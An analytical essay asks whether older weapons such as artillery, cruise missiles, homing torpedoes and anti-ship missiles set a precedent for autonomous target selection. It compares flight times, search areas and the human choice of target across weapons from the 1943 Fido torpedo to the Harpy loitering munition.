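# Do cruise missiles, artillery and fire-and-forget weapons set a precedent for autonomous target selection?

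## The gap between a human decision and a weapon's effect

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon system that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. States have debated how to treat such weapons since 2014, in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Part of the debate is about history. A gun crew cannot call back a shell, and for most of the history of war nobody could call back anything that a soldier had thrown, shot or dropped. Some people therefore hold that armed forces settled long ago whether a weapon may finish an attack with no person in control of it. Put as premises, their argument from precedent runs like this:

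1. Armed forces have long accepted weapons that go on acting after human control over them ends.
2. Autonomous weapon systems also go on acting after human control over them ends.
3. So autonomous weapon systems raise no new question of principle.

Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, comes close to claiming such a precedent. Work, who was US deputy secretary of defense until 2017, counts eight decades of American weapons with autonomous functions, starting with a homing torpedo first used in combat in May 1943. He writes that American fighters long ago "gave weapons their proxy" to pick out and strike targets in the last stage of an attack. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, point out that "fire and forget" was the norm from the sling until guided weapons acquired communications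 links, and that people have attacked places they could not see since at least the catapult. But they reject the conclusion that this history sets a precedent for autonomous target selection. If every missile that homes in on something counted as selecting its target, they remark, the whole discussion would be "a lot of fuss for nothing", which they don't believe it is.

The two premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion also requires that the end of human control be the only feature of an autonomous weapon that could raise a question of principle. Rifles and poison gas both kill at a distance, yet nobody concludes from the acceptance of rifles that gas raises no new questions. So it matters exactly what the older weapons share with the newer ones, and "a gap between the human decision and the effect" is too loose a description because it can mean any of three things.

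The gap between a human decision and a weapon's effect can be a gap in time, information or choice. The gap in time, called the time lag, is the interval between the last human decision and the effect. There is a gap in information when the person who made the decision no longer knows what is at the aim point when the weapon arrives. There is a gap in choice when no human has picked the particular object of the attack. These gaps often occur together, but they can also occur separately. An operator who watches a screen while a ship's defensive gun selects incoming missiles may have very good information without having chosen any of the targets.

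### Weapons that select nothing

Artillery shows the gaps in time and information in their plainest form. Balon and Komenda, in *Analysis of the 155 mm ERFB/BB Projectile Trajectory*, calculated the flight of a long-range shell from the Slovak Zuzana howitzer, using a model that they had fitted to firing tests from 2002 and 2003. With the long-range propelling charge, the shell leaves the barrel at 908 metres per second. If the crew raises the barrel to about 28 degrees, the shell climbs to 5.8 kilometres and lands 30.4 kilometres away after 70 seconds. At about 65 degrees it climbs to nearly 20 kilometres and lands at much the same distance, 31.5 kilometres, after 130 seconds. A minute and a half is thus a fair middle figure for a shot of some 30 kilometres, though the real time depends heavily on the arc. (The steeper shot also lies beyond the elevations in the firing tests, so its time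 rests on the model alone.)

Nothing that happens on the ground during the shell's minute or two of flight, such as a bus turning on to the road below, changes where it lands. The model of its flight includes gravity, air drag, lift, the sideways force of the air on a spinning body, the Earth's rotation, and the reduction in drag from a small charge burning in the shell's base. None of these depends on events on the ground. A simple fuze in the nose sets off the explosive when the shell strikes something, or a moment afterwards.

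A cruise missile fired at fixed coordinates can stretch the interval to nearly two hours. The U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021), a public fact file, gives the current land-attack versions a range of 1,600 kilometres. GlobalSpec, an engineering site, reproduces Navy figures from 2017 that put the speed at about 880 kilometres an hour, and the trade publication Naval Technology gives the same number. At that speed, the full distance takes about one hour and 49 minutes. Unlike a shell, the missile steers the whole way, fixing its position by satellite signals and by comparing the terrain beneath it with a stored map. But it steers towards a point that people chose before launch. In *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre distinguishes between the missile flying itself and a person picking the target. More than 2,300 Tomahawks have been fired in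 combat since January 1991, according to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* (2025), a product page of the Navy's aviation command.

To make the times easier to judge, the last column of this table shows how far a bus travels at a steady 50 kilometres an hour while the weapon is in the air.

| Shot | Distance | Time of flight | Distance a bus covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howitzer shell, low arc | 30.4 km | 70 seconds | 1.0 km |
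| Howitzer shell, maximum range | 38.5 km | 112 seconds | 1.6 km |
| Howitzer shell, high arc | 31.5 km | 130 seconds | 1.8 km |
| Cruise missile, full range | 1,600 km | 1 hour 49 minutes | 91 km |

That column roughly measures the gap in information. To be certain when firing that no bus will be at the aim point on impact, the gun crew on the low arc would have to account for every vehicle within a kilometre of it, an area of about 3 square kilometres. For the cruise missile, the radius is 91 kilometres and the area some 26,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Sicily. Nobody tracks all this traffic, and according to Scharre and Horowitz, commanders instead judge by the nature of the target and how likely civilian harm is at that location. The longer the flight, the more the decision depends on a forecast rather than knowledge.

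The time lag can be shorter than the flight time, however. The version of the Tomahawk that entered service in 2004 has a two-way satellite link that lets a controller redirect it in flight to one of 15 preprogrammed alternative targets or to any new coordinates. The U.S. Navy says the missile can also circle over an area and send back pictures from an onboard camera. If a controller reviews the strike ten minutes before impact and lets it go ahead, the time lag is ten minutes, however long the missile has been flying. The link does little to close the gap in information unless somebody is also watching the aim point, because a controller with no news from the target has no reason to redirect the missile.

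### The bus on the bridge

On 1 May 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO attacked a bridge at Lužane, north of Pristina in Kosovo. NATO (1999) said the next day that a bus had crossed the bridge "after weapon release", and that it could not confirm any civilian deaths. The Independent reported at least 23 dead, including children, while Serbian media reported 60. The newspaper also reported that the two laser-guided bombs went where the pilot had aimed them.

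A similar thing had happened less than three weeks earlier at Grdelica, in Serbia, where at least ten people died. *Grdelica train bombing* (Giugni, 2024), a case study that draws on the review by a committee of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, recounts that the pilot was targeting a railway bridge on a supply route and noticed a train too late to steer the bomb away. The bridge was still standing, so the pilot attacked it again, aiming for the other end.

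Both weapons came from aircraft, so neither case exactly matches a shell or a cruise missile, but that difference makes them instructive. At Grdelica a person still had some control over the bomb and saw the train, but too late to act. A long time lag widens the gap in information, but neither a short lag nor human control closes it.

A gap in choice, in the strict sense, requires that the presence of some object determines where the force goes and that no human picked out that object beforehand. Those who argue from precedent can reply that nobody picked the bus, so this gap is as old as the other two. But the bus meets only the second condition. People had picked the bridge, and the bombs would have struck the same spot if the bus had been a kilometre down the road. A shell on its way to fixed coordinates also fails the first condition, as does a cruise missile. Both hit whatever is at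 the aim point, so neither can be said to select anything.

### Weapons that steer towards an object

A fire-and-forget weapon, in the modern sense, is a guided weapon that needs no further human input after launch. Many such weapons carry a seeker, which is a sensor and processor that detect an object and steer the weapon towards it. Some seekers detect heat, noise or radio emissions that the object gives off, while others send out radar pulses and detect the echo. With these weapons, the object determines where the force goes, since a missile following an aircraft turns when the aircraft turns.

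Whether a human has picked the object depends partly on when the seeker acquires it. With lock-on before launch, the seeker acquires the object before the person fires. With lock-on after launch, it acquires the object in flight, typically because the sensor could not detect the target at launch.

Scharre explains the difference between locking on before and after launch with the example of a shot between two aircraft too far apart for the pilots to see each other. A computer presents the pilot with a possible target, mostly from radar data. Even before firing, the pilot has no picture of the other aircraft, and judges whether to attack from its height, its speed, its response to an electronic identification signal and the general situation. If the missile locks on before launch, it receives data on that particular aircraft. If it locks on after launch, it carries no such data. It flies to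 a point in space, switches on its seeker and homes in on whatever there fits its settings. The pilot therefore has to time and direct the shot so that only the intended aircraft or group is in the seeker's field of view when it switches on.

In Scharre's account, the human has still chosen the target and the machine only completes the delivery. That seems right for lock-on before launch. For lock-on after launch, it is right only if the pilot correctly predicts which aircraft the seeker will find, because the missile cannot distinguish the intended aircraft from another that fits the same settings. The human choice then lies in how the pilot uses the weapon and cannot be found by examining the missile alone. A seeker that searches a wide area for something to attack further weakens the link between the human's choice and what the weapon hits.

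### What "select and engage" means

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon system rest on two verbs, "select" and "engage". Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds them in the US Defense Department's directive, in the wording of the International Committee of the Red Cross and, with "identify" added, in the draft text at Geneva. To engage a target is to use force against it. The meaning of "select" is less clear. According to Sari, these systems are usually assumed not to define for themselves what they may attack. People set a target category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and describe it by a target profile, the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as indicating a target. The system then compares its sensor readings with the profile and finds the actual vehicle. It is unclear whether "selection" covers only that last step or also the operator's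 choice of category. If it covers both, target selection is always partly human, even in a weapon that everyone would call autonomous.

Another weakness of the bare formula is that a homing missile can seem to satisfy it, because its seeker does, in a sense, settle on something. Scharre and Horowitz therefore define an autonomous weapon system as one intended to select and engage targets where no human has decided on those specific targets. A specific target is a particular object or person, or a group in one place, that a human has picked out. Their wording also has the advantage of using "decision" only for people, so nobody needs to settle whether a machine can make one.

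The strength of the argument from precedent depends on how selection is defined. If a seeker's lock counts as selection, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War, and the precedent exists almost by definition. If a weapon selects a target only when no human picked that specific target, an autonomous weapon shares the gaps in time and information with a howitzer shell and adds a gap in choice. Shells and fixed-coordinate missiles then offer no precedent for the gap in choice, which is the part in dispute, so the argument has to rest on weapons with seekers, especially those that lock on after launch.

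### Difference in kind and permissibility

Even if the gap in choice makes autonomous weapons different in kind, it would not follow that their use is wrong. Although Work stresses continuity, he sees a real difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A human chooses the target or target group before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a human activates it. He accepts that autonomous weapons carry a higher risk of striking civilians or friendly forces, but would still let commanders use both types, provided that the attack begins with a deliberate human decision and stays within set limits.

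The reverse combination is just as coherent. A critic could deny that the two sorts of weapon differ in kind and object to both, arguing that nobody should fire a missile at a place that no one will have looked at for nearly two hours when it arrives. That critic would treat the similarity as a reason to object to the older weapons too.

Whether autonomous target selection is permissible depends on other questions. Michael Horowitz, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, asks whether autonomous weapons can operate effectively, whether people can remain accountable for them, and whether handing life-and-death decisions to machines inherently undermines human dignity. Eighty years of homing weapons provide some evidence about effectiveness, at least for the targets and surroundings in which armed forces used them. This record hardly helps with the question of dignity, and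 it helps less with accountability than with effectiveness because in most of those attacks a person had chosen the target and could answer for the choice.

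## Weapons that find their target after launch

The bridges at Lužane and Grdelica stayed in place, and only the traffic on them changed. A ship, however, can move while a long-range missile is in flight, so a missile that steers to fixed coordinates will probably hit open water. This is the main practical reason engineers build weapons that search for a target.

### How far a ship can go in 31 minutes

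One example is the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), a version of the Tomahawk that entered service in the early 1980s. A U.S. Navy training manual gives its range as 250 nautical miles, and *Tomahawk* (Missile Defense Project, 2024), a reference page of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives it as 460 kilometres. At the Tomahawk's speed of 880 kilometres an hour, a flight of that length takes about 31 minutes.

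Suppose that the target can steam at 30 knots, which is 30 nautical miles an hour, and that the missile receives no news after launch. Let v be the ship's top speed and t the time since anyone last knew its position. The ship can then be up to vt from that position, which here is 30 × 0.523, or 15.7 nautical miles. It may have gone in any direction, so it can be anywhere in a circle with an area of

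A = π(vt)² = πv²t² ≈ 770 square nautical miles.

That is about 2,650 square kilometres, slightly more than Luxembourg. The area grows with the square of the time since the ship's position was reported, so an old report enlarges it quickly. If the report was already half an hour old at launch, the radius almost doubles and the area grows to nearly 3,000 square nautical miles. A missile twice as fast, fired on a fresh report, would reduce the original area to a quarter.

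According to Work, the crew fired the TASM along a bearing to an enemy ship, with an estimate of the distance. If the missile found nothing when it got there, it was designed to begin a radar search covering the area the ship could have reached at maximum speed since launch.

A bridge does not move, so v is zero and the search area stays zero however long the flight takes. The people on the bridge may change during the flight, but the missile does not have to search for them. A weapon aimed at a moving target may therefore need a seeker after a lag of half an hour, while a land-attack Tomahawk does not need one after a lag of nearly two hours. The length of the lag is a poor guide to what a weapon has to determine for itself.

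The land-attack and anti-ship Tomahawks had much the same body but quite different guidance. For the land-attack version, planners programmed every turn, climb and change of speed before launch, according to *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory* (Hatch, Luber and Walker, 1992), a history of a laboratory that helped develop the missile. The anti-ship version carried a radar seeker, because the sea has no hills to compare with a stored map and a map could not have shown where the ship was.

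### Prediction, updates and the cost of searching

The circle is a worst case. A ship whose crew does not expect an attack will probably hold its course, and the attacker can aim ahead of it. Becker (1986), in *An Analytical High Value Target Acquisition Model*, a thesis at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, treats the ship's position and its velocity as two separate uncertainties, each with a bell-shaped probability distribution. If σ₀ is the standard deviation of the position along one axis at the time of the report, and σᵥ that of the velocity, the standard deviation after a time t is

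σ(t) = √(σ₀² + σᵥ²t²).

If a ship's position is initially uncertain by 3 nautical miles and its velocity by 5 knots, the combined uncertainty after 31 minutes is only 4 nautical miles, so the ship is probably in a small part of the full circle. Becker warns that this estimate assumes steady motion, which is a poor assumption once the enemy is aware of the attack. It then makes more sense to assume that the ship is fleeing from its last known position.

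Another remedy is to send the missile an updated target position during its flight. In 2021, the U.S. Navy planned to add a seeker to some of its newer Tomahawks so that they could attack ships. If such a missile flew the full 1,600 kilometres using only its launch data, a ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within about 9,300 square nautical miles. If a controller sent the missile a new position ten minutes before arrival, the area would shrink to 79 square nautical miles. But Work points out that a communications link would have added to the cost of another American weapon and given an enemy something new to attack.

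The missile must then search for the ship, which uses fuel. In Becker's worked example, the seeker covers a strip 6 nautical miles wide. At the TASM's speed, it would sweep about 48 square nautical miles a minute and take 16 minutes to cover the whole circle of 770 square nautical miles. In that time the missile would fly another 240 kilometres, more than half its range, and the ship would keep moving. An operator must therefore either fire from closer in to allow a thorough search, or fire from the full distance and search only the part of the circle where the ship is most likely to be.

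A seeker supplies some of the information about the target's position that no one had at launch. The more objects its sensor could mistake for the intended target, the less control the person who launched the weapon has over which one it hits. The number of such objects varies considerably among weapons built since 1943.

### Torpedoes that steer by sound

Acoustic homing torpedoes were the first weapons of this kind to see combat in numbers. They detected their targets with hydrophones, or underwater microphones. If the noise of a propeller was louder on the left, the torpedo turned left. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* explains that it was hard in 1942 to keep two amplifiers evenly matched, so early designs switched a single amplifier between the left and right channels. The American Mark 24, known as Fido, used a similar arrangement to steer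 up and down as well.

Fido was an anti-submarine torpedo dropped from aircraft. An aircrew that had found a U-boat chose where and when to drop it, and the torpedo then homed on sound alone. Fandom's *Mark 24 mine*, a wiki article that draws on the Navy's official torpedo history, lists four hydrophones tuned to 24 kilohertz and a speed of 12 knots for 10 minutes. That gave Fido a range of about 3.7 kilometres, which confined it to a circle of about 43 square kilometres around the point where it entered the water. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Navy's Use of Torpedoes* credits Fido with about 15 percent of the enemy submarines sunk from 1943 to the end of the war, and describes a homing torpedo as one that "attacked what it heard".

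The German counterpart was the Zaunkönig, or Wren, which U-boats fired at the warships escorting a convoy. Scharre and Horowitz describe it as running straight for 400 metres and then switching on two hydrophones. They call it the first guided munition, although Fido was first used in combat four months earlier. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of a U.S. Navy report, explains that the crew aimed it like any other torpedo, on a collision course with a ship. The seeker effectively made the ship a bigger target, because the torpedo needed only to pass close enough to detect the propellers, whereas an ordinary one had to meet the hull itself.

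Scharre and Horowitz conclude that the Wren torpedo was much like an unguided projectile with a device for correcting the aim. They point out that submariners did not launch it to look for ships, because that would have wasted a torpedo. The comparison is a fair account of how crews used the Wren, but a less complete one of which ships it could tell apart. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, reports that the designers tuned it to noise at around 24.5 kilohertz, which matched the propellers of an escort travelling at 10 to 18 knots. That excluded many ships, but the torpedo could not distinguish between two escorts at the same speed. If a second escort passed nearer, the torpedo might follow it instead of the one the submarine's captain had chosen.

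The same sort of seeker can be used in a weapon that nobody aims at a specific target. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the United States fielded in 1979, held a homing torpedo in a capsule anchored to the sea floor. In Work's account, its sonar ignored surface ships and listened only for submarines. When it detected a hostile submarine, the mine would release the torpedo to home in on it. The people who laid the mine chose its location and the type of target, then left. They had no particular submarine in mind, and the one that eventually set off the mine might not yet have put to sea.

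### Anti-ship missiles that search by radar

After an Egyptian patrol boat sank the Israeli destroyer Elath with a cruise missile in 1967, the U.S. Navy began to look for a comparable weapon. The result was Harpoon, which entered service in 1977. Hatch and colleagues call it a "launch and leave" weapon, because the ship, submarine or aircraft that fires it has nothing more to do. Before launch, people select an aim point, any intermediate points on the route, and how the missile will search and make its final attack. The missile flies this course very low over the water with its seeker switched off, using a heading reference and an altimeter. Near the target, it turns on its radar and searches. When the radar detects a target, the seeker locks on and steers the missile into it.

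Radar works at night and in bad weather, but waves return echoes too. Engineers flew experimental radars in an old B-25 bomber, as low as 50 feet above the water, to find out how to make a ship stand out from the sea. They also built jammers to try to fool the seeker, then improved its resistance to them. This work helped the missile tell ships from other objects, but a stronger echo does not solve the further problem of telling the intended ship from those nearby.

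The TASM used a similar seeker over a much longer distance, and the Navy was not sure that it could aim the missile. In a series of exercises called Outlaw Shark, it tested whether combining reports of ships' positions from many sources would let it aim a shot of hundreds of miles. Crews simulated launches in the Mediterranean from a surface ship and a submarine, with a ground station at Naples, and the method worked. On the ships that later carried the missile, the control system displayed the combined reports, selected search patterns and calculated the probability of success, so a person could see before firing how likely the missile was to find the target ship.

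*Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an entry in an online directory of American missiles, describes how the TASM searched for a target. The missile flew a winding path across the area where the target was expected to be, listened for radar emissions from enemy ships, and then used its own radar to lock on to a target it had detected.

Becker's thesis offers a rare public calculation of which ship such a missile would hit. It models a generic missile, rather than Harpoon or the TASM, attacking one valuable ship, such as an aircraft carrier, among escorts scattered at random around it. The missile flies straight along its launch bearing and switches on its seeker to search a rectangular area of sea. The seeker checks the ships it detects one at a time, from nearest to farthest. When it checks the carrier, it has a 97 percent chance of locking on, compared with 40 percent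 for each escort. Once it locks on, it stops searching.

A longer box is more likely to contain the carrier, but it also takes in more escorts that the missile will check first. The table gives Becker's results for one missile that gets through the defences, with eight escorts within 12 nautical miles of the carrier and the box set to the best length in each case. The inputs are hypothetical.

| Standard deviation of the carrier's position | Search box (nautical miles) | Chance that the box contains the carrier | If it does, missile homes on the carrier | If it does, missile homes on an escort |
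|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 nautical miles | 8.0 × 6 | 93% | 84% | 12% |
| 3 nautical miles | 10.1 × 6 | 62% | 78% | 19% |
| 9 nautical miles | 17.1 × 6 | 16% | 65% | 32% |

As the attacker's knowledge gets worse, the missile becomes more likely to miss the carrier and, when the carrier is in the box, more likely to hit something else. The share of escorts rises from about one in eight to almost one in three, even though the seeker is no worse at telling the ships apart. Multiplying the probabilities in the last row gives only about an 11 percent chance that the missile homes on its intended target.

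In this model every mistaken hit is on another enemy warship, which an attacker may not mind. Becker concedes that a random scatter of ships might seem more like merchant traffic in a sea lane than a naval formation. If the other ships were merchant vessels that the seeker was equally likely to select, the calculation would give the same 32 percent, but the mistaken hits would be on merchant ships. How far the human's choice of one ship protects the others therefore depends on the position report, the seeker and the surrounding traffic.

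This may be why experts have had trouble classifying the TASM. Scharre and Horowitz put it among loitering munitions, which they say people launch without a specific target. Work also counts it as autonomous, but says that crews fired it at an enemy ship. Work's description fits the targeting system better, since Outlaw Shark was devoted to finding particular ships to shoot at.

### Missiles that follow radar emissions

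An anti-radiation missile homes in on the signals of a radar, typically one that guides air defences. The radar's crew can therefore frustrate the attack by switching the radar off, whereas a ship's crew cannot stop the hull from reflecting a missile's radar signals.

Most ground radars stay in place while they transmit, so an anti-radiation missile's seeker corrects more for uncertainty about the radar's location than for its movement. A person chooses the radar and fires toward it, and the missile determines the exact point of impact by following the radar's signal. The signal can reveal the type of radar but not what is beside the antenna.

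Scharre and Horowitz's American example is the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, or HARM. They give it a maximum range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, which keeps it in the air for about four and a half minutes. Because the flight is so short, they argue, the person firing it must know of a specific radar. A homing missile cannot patrol, so if there is no target in its seeker's field of view when the seeker turns on, it will probably run out of fuel and fail. Firing it in the hope of finding a target would therefore be pointless.

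The argument is good as an account of habits and incentives. People have little reason to waste an expensive missile, and this is a more dependable assurance than a rule soldiers would have to remember. But it establishes only that a person had a particular radar in mind. If two radars of the same type are transmitting in the missile's field of view, the short flight does not determine which one it follows. The four and a half minutes do limit how many radars it could follow, because the missile covers little ground and few new radars will start transmitting in that time.

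### Munitions that scan as they fall

Tanks and other armoured vehicles pose the same problem as ships on a smaller scale, but they are harder to target because they usually come in groups. An attacker may know where a column is but be unable to aim at each vehicle. Sensor-fuzed munitions therefore spread many small weapons over the group, each of which scans for a vehicle beneath it.

The CBU-97 is an American bomb of this sort, and the CBU-105 is the same bomb with a tail kit that corrects for the wind. It opens in the air and releases canisters, which descend by parachute and throw out a total of 40 small discs called skeets. Each skeet spins as it flies, sweeping its sensors across the ground. If the readings match an armoured vehicle, the skeet explodes and drives a slug of metal down through the roof, where armour is thin. Work says that the skeets combine laser and infrared sensors,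 and that one bomb can best attack a group in an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 7 hectares. Divided evenly, that would give each skeet a square with sides of about 42 metres. Work also says that a higher release extends the area to 15 acres, but this conflicts with his first figure, since 1,500 by 500 feet is already about 17 acres.

Two European weapons, the Franco-Swedish BONUS and the German SMArt 155, do the same from a howitzer. The shell flies for a minute or two and then ejects its submunitions over the target area. Each spins as it falls, SMArt's under a parachute and BONUS's on small wings. The sensor points down at an angle, so it scans the ground in a tightening spiral as the submunition descends. When the submunition detects a vehicle, it fires from above, as a skeet does. Unlike a missile, it does not steer toward the vehicle. The submunitions of all three weapons destroy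 themselves if they find no target.

Scharre and Horowitz write that a weapon like this is useless unless the person launching it knows where the vehicles are, because it cannot loiter or search an area several kilometres across. A calculation supports this. During a howitzer shell's 70-second flight on a low arc, a column driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers nearly 600 metres, more than the length of the CBU-105's footprint. Someone has to know where the column is and predict its movement closely, or the submunitions will land on empty ground.

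A person chooses the group of vehicles, but the sensors determine which vehicles within the footprint the submunitions strike. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) note in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* that such artillery rounds were called autonomous or artificial-intelligence munitions in the 1990s, although a person still consciously decided at a definite moment to engage a target. The definition of a specific target includes a group in one place, so by choosing the group, the person has chosen a specific target.

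Suppose a bus is driving past the column, within those 7 hectares. No human has picked it as a target, but a skeet may fire at it if its heat and outline fit the target profile. The bus would be in danger from an ordinary shell if it were near the aim point, whereas it may be safe there from a sensor-fuzed munition. But if it resembles an armoured vehicle closely enough, its presence can itself trigger an attack. The sensor thus reduces one risk to bystanders and creates another, and the balance depends on how narrow the profile is.

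### A weapon that waits for a radar

Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. Like HARM, it attacks enemy radars, but it can search a wide area for them. A crew launches it from a vehicle behind the front, and it navigates by itself to the area that people have assigned to it. There it flies a search pattern, listens for radar signals and compares them with a stored library of enemy radar emissions. When it finds a match, it dives on the source. In Work's general description, such weapons do not attack a potential target that is not in their library.

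Before the launch, people therefore choose the area and the types of radar that may be attacked, and so set the conditions for an attack, but they do not choose the individual radar. Saxon (2016) observes in the Leiden doctoral dissertation *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that the last human decision is to launch the weapon rather than to judge a target.

Scharre and Horowitz give Harpy a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours, 36 times as long as HARM. If the assigned area is 200 kilometres away, Harpy has more than an hour and a half to search it. It can stay up this long because it flies slowly, which would be a serious fault in a missile chasing a ship.

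Harpy's added time in the air allows new objects to become targets after the last human decision, whereas the anti-ship missile's flight time only made the position of a known object uncertain. The radar that a crew wants to hit with a HARM is already there when they fire, but the radar that Harpy will strike may be switched off or somewhere else at launch, and the crew may have no evidence that it exists. A mobile radar can drive into the area an hour later, start transmitting and become the target.

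Scharre and Horowitz stress that the sensor and algorithm of a loitering munition may be no more sophisticated than those of a homing missile. The two differ in endurance and in the size of the area they can search, and therefore in how people can use them. The term "fire and forget" tends to hide this difference, because it is used for homing missiles and Harpy's maker has also applied it to Harpy. Saxon attributes similar capabilities to Harpoon. Both weapons search for a target without help, but Harpoon does so at the end of a flight towards a selected aim point, while Harpy can spend most of its flight searching.

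The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, a cancelled American project, illustrates how large an area a loitering weapon can search. The United States developed it after the Gulf War of 1991 to find mobile missile launchers, whose crews fired and then quickly hid. According to Work, it could fly up to 70 miles and then search a box of 62 square miles, or about 160 square kilometres, for anything whose signature matched its library. If the targets were closer, it had more fuel left and could search a larger area. The 62-square-mile box was more than 2,000 times the size of the CBU-105's footprint, and a person would have had to take responsibility in advance for everything in it that might resemble a launcher.

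How armed forces have used Harpy is less certain than how it works. Saxon quotes promotional material that describes Harpy loitering "for many hours" and attacking radars autonomously. But in June 2015 the company told him that a person always takes part in acquiring the target, and that the loitering mode did not exist in its current systems. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the company had changed the product or meant something narrower by its assurance. Bode and Watts (2023) find in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that experts widely regard Harpy as an autonomous weapon system, but that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded it in an autonomous mode. Most of the later loitering munitions they studied come with a promise that an operator authorises each strike. Harpy is therefore good evidence that a weapon can select a radar that no human has picked, but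 much weaker evidence that states routinely let it do so.

### Times and areas compared

The times in this table follow from published ranges, speeds and endurance. The area for the anti-ship missile is the full circle that a 30-knot ship could reach, which is a larger area than the missile could search at its maximum range.

| Weapon type and example | Flight or search time | Search area | Target profile | Did a human know of a particular target? |
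|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic homing torpedo (Fido) | Up to 10 minutes | At most 43 km² around the drop point | Propeller noise at about 24 kilohertz | Yes, a submarine |
| Radar-guided anti-ship missile (TASM) | About 31 minutes at full range | Up to 2,650 km² | A ship's radar emissions and radar echo | Yes, a ship at an estimated position |
| Anti-radiation missile (HARM) | About 4.5 minutes | The seeker's field of view | Radar emissions | Yes, a radar |
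| Sensor-fuzed munition (CBU-105) | The last part of the fall | About 0.07 km² | Infrared and laser readings of an armoured vehicle | Yes, a group of vehicles, but no single one |
| Loitering munition (Harpy) | At least 2.7 hours | A "wide area", in the maker's words | Radar emissions that match a stored library | No, only a target category |

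## The view that autonomous selection continues an accepted practice

Critics distinguish Harpy from a homing torpedo because Harpy can attack a radar that no person has picked out. Supporters of continuity see this as a smaller change, because they think a person takes responsibility for an attack by deciding to begin it, and weapons have finished attacks on their own since the 1940s. In their view, a weapon that also finds its target does somewhat more, but its use still depends on the same kind of human decision.

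Work gives the most detailed historical account supporting this view, and classifies weapons by whether they only home in on a target or also search for one.

### Work's five types of weapon

| Type | What people fix beforehand | What the weapon then does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: fire-and-forget | A specific target or aim point | Homes in on it | Fido; the BAT, a radar-guided glide bomb of 1945 |
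| Semi-autonomous: two-stage fire-and-forget | A specific group of targets close together | Flies to the group and releases submunitions, each of which selects a target in it | CBU-105 |
| Autonomous: static search | A location and a class of target | Waits there, then detects and attacks | CAPTOR |
| Autonomous: bounded search | A search area and a class of target | Hunts for targets in the area | TASM, LOCAAS |
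| Autonomous: human-supervised | The decision to switch on the automatic mode | Selects and engages targets while an operator can override it | The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems |

The two-stage type is closest to the boundary. Each skeet of a CBU-105 selects which vehicle to attack, but Work counts the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person has approved an attack on the group. He acknowledges that some readers of the US directive on autonomy disagree. "Static search" and "bounded search" are his own terms. The directive does not cover mines, so CAPTOR does not officially count as an autonomous weapon.

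Scharre and Horowitz warn that people who argue about future weapons sometimes start from an "idealized version of human control" that has little to do with real war. When American bombers attacked Germany in the Second World War, for example, people chose every target but had little control over what the bombs hit. By Work's figures, half the bombs fell more than 3,300 feet from the target. A circle of that radius covers about 3.2 square kilometres, some 45 times the area one CBU-105 can attack most effectively.

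People also choose the wrong targets. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and says that human operators made most of these mistakes. A fair comparison is therefore between a new weapon and the actual performance of crews, though the new weapon may still do worse.

### The argument from history

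For eighty years, seekers have sometimes determined which of several objects a weapon hits. The Zaunkönig torpedo homed in on one of the escort ships near it, and the skeet submunitions that American aircraft dropped in Iraq in 2003 selected among the vehicles below them. Work describes such weapons as "effective, reliable, and safe in combat", and sees the next generation as an improvement on them. A supporter can argue that if a sensor may select among the vehicles in a field, it may also select among the radars in a valley.

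Most of this record, however, concerns the two semi-autonomous types. There is much less of a record for weapons that search for targets. The TASM never saw combat. LOCAAS is a precedent for not fielding such weapons. It passed its tests, but according to Work the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer. Human-supervised air defences are widely used and select targets that no person has picked, but an operator watches them and can intervene.

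Supporters can point out that small steps lead from the torpedo to a weapon like Harpy. Harpy differs from HARM mainly in that it can stay in the air 36 times as long. In a hypothetical series of anti-radar weapons, each able to fly 10 percent longer than the one before, Harpy would be 38 steps from HARM. Few people would see a question of principle in a 10 percent increase in endurance, and if no single step raises one, the whole series may seem to raise none.

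However, small differences add up. Someone who warms a bath by a tenth of a degree at a time will eventually make it scalding, although nobody could feel any one of the changes. Across the series of missiles, the chance that the radar they strike was somewhere else or switched off at launch also grows; it is slight for HARM and may be large for Harpy. At some point, the crew stops firing at a radar it knows about and starts relying on one to appear. That change is real even if nobody can say at which of the 38 steps it happens.

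Lawmakers often draw a line on a gradual scale, as they do with speed limits, knowing that a slightly different number would have served as well. This answers a supporter who may object that a difference nobody can locate is useless to a soldier or a lawyer. The reasoning from small steps also has no stopping point, since each new weapon becomes the precedent for the next. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), an article co-written by the philosopher Nathan Wood, describes early autonomous weapons as comparatively simple and constrained, and predicts that AI will allow longer and more open-ended deployments. If small steps were enough, they would justify a deployment of any length without anyone having to examine it.

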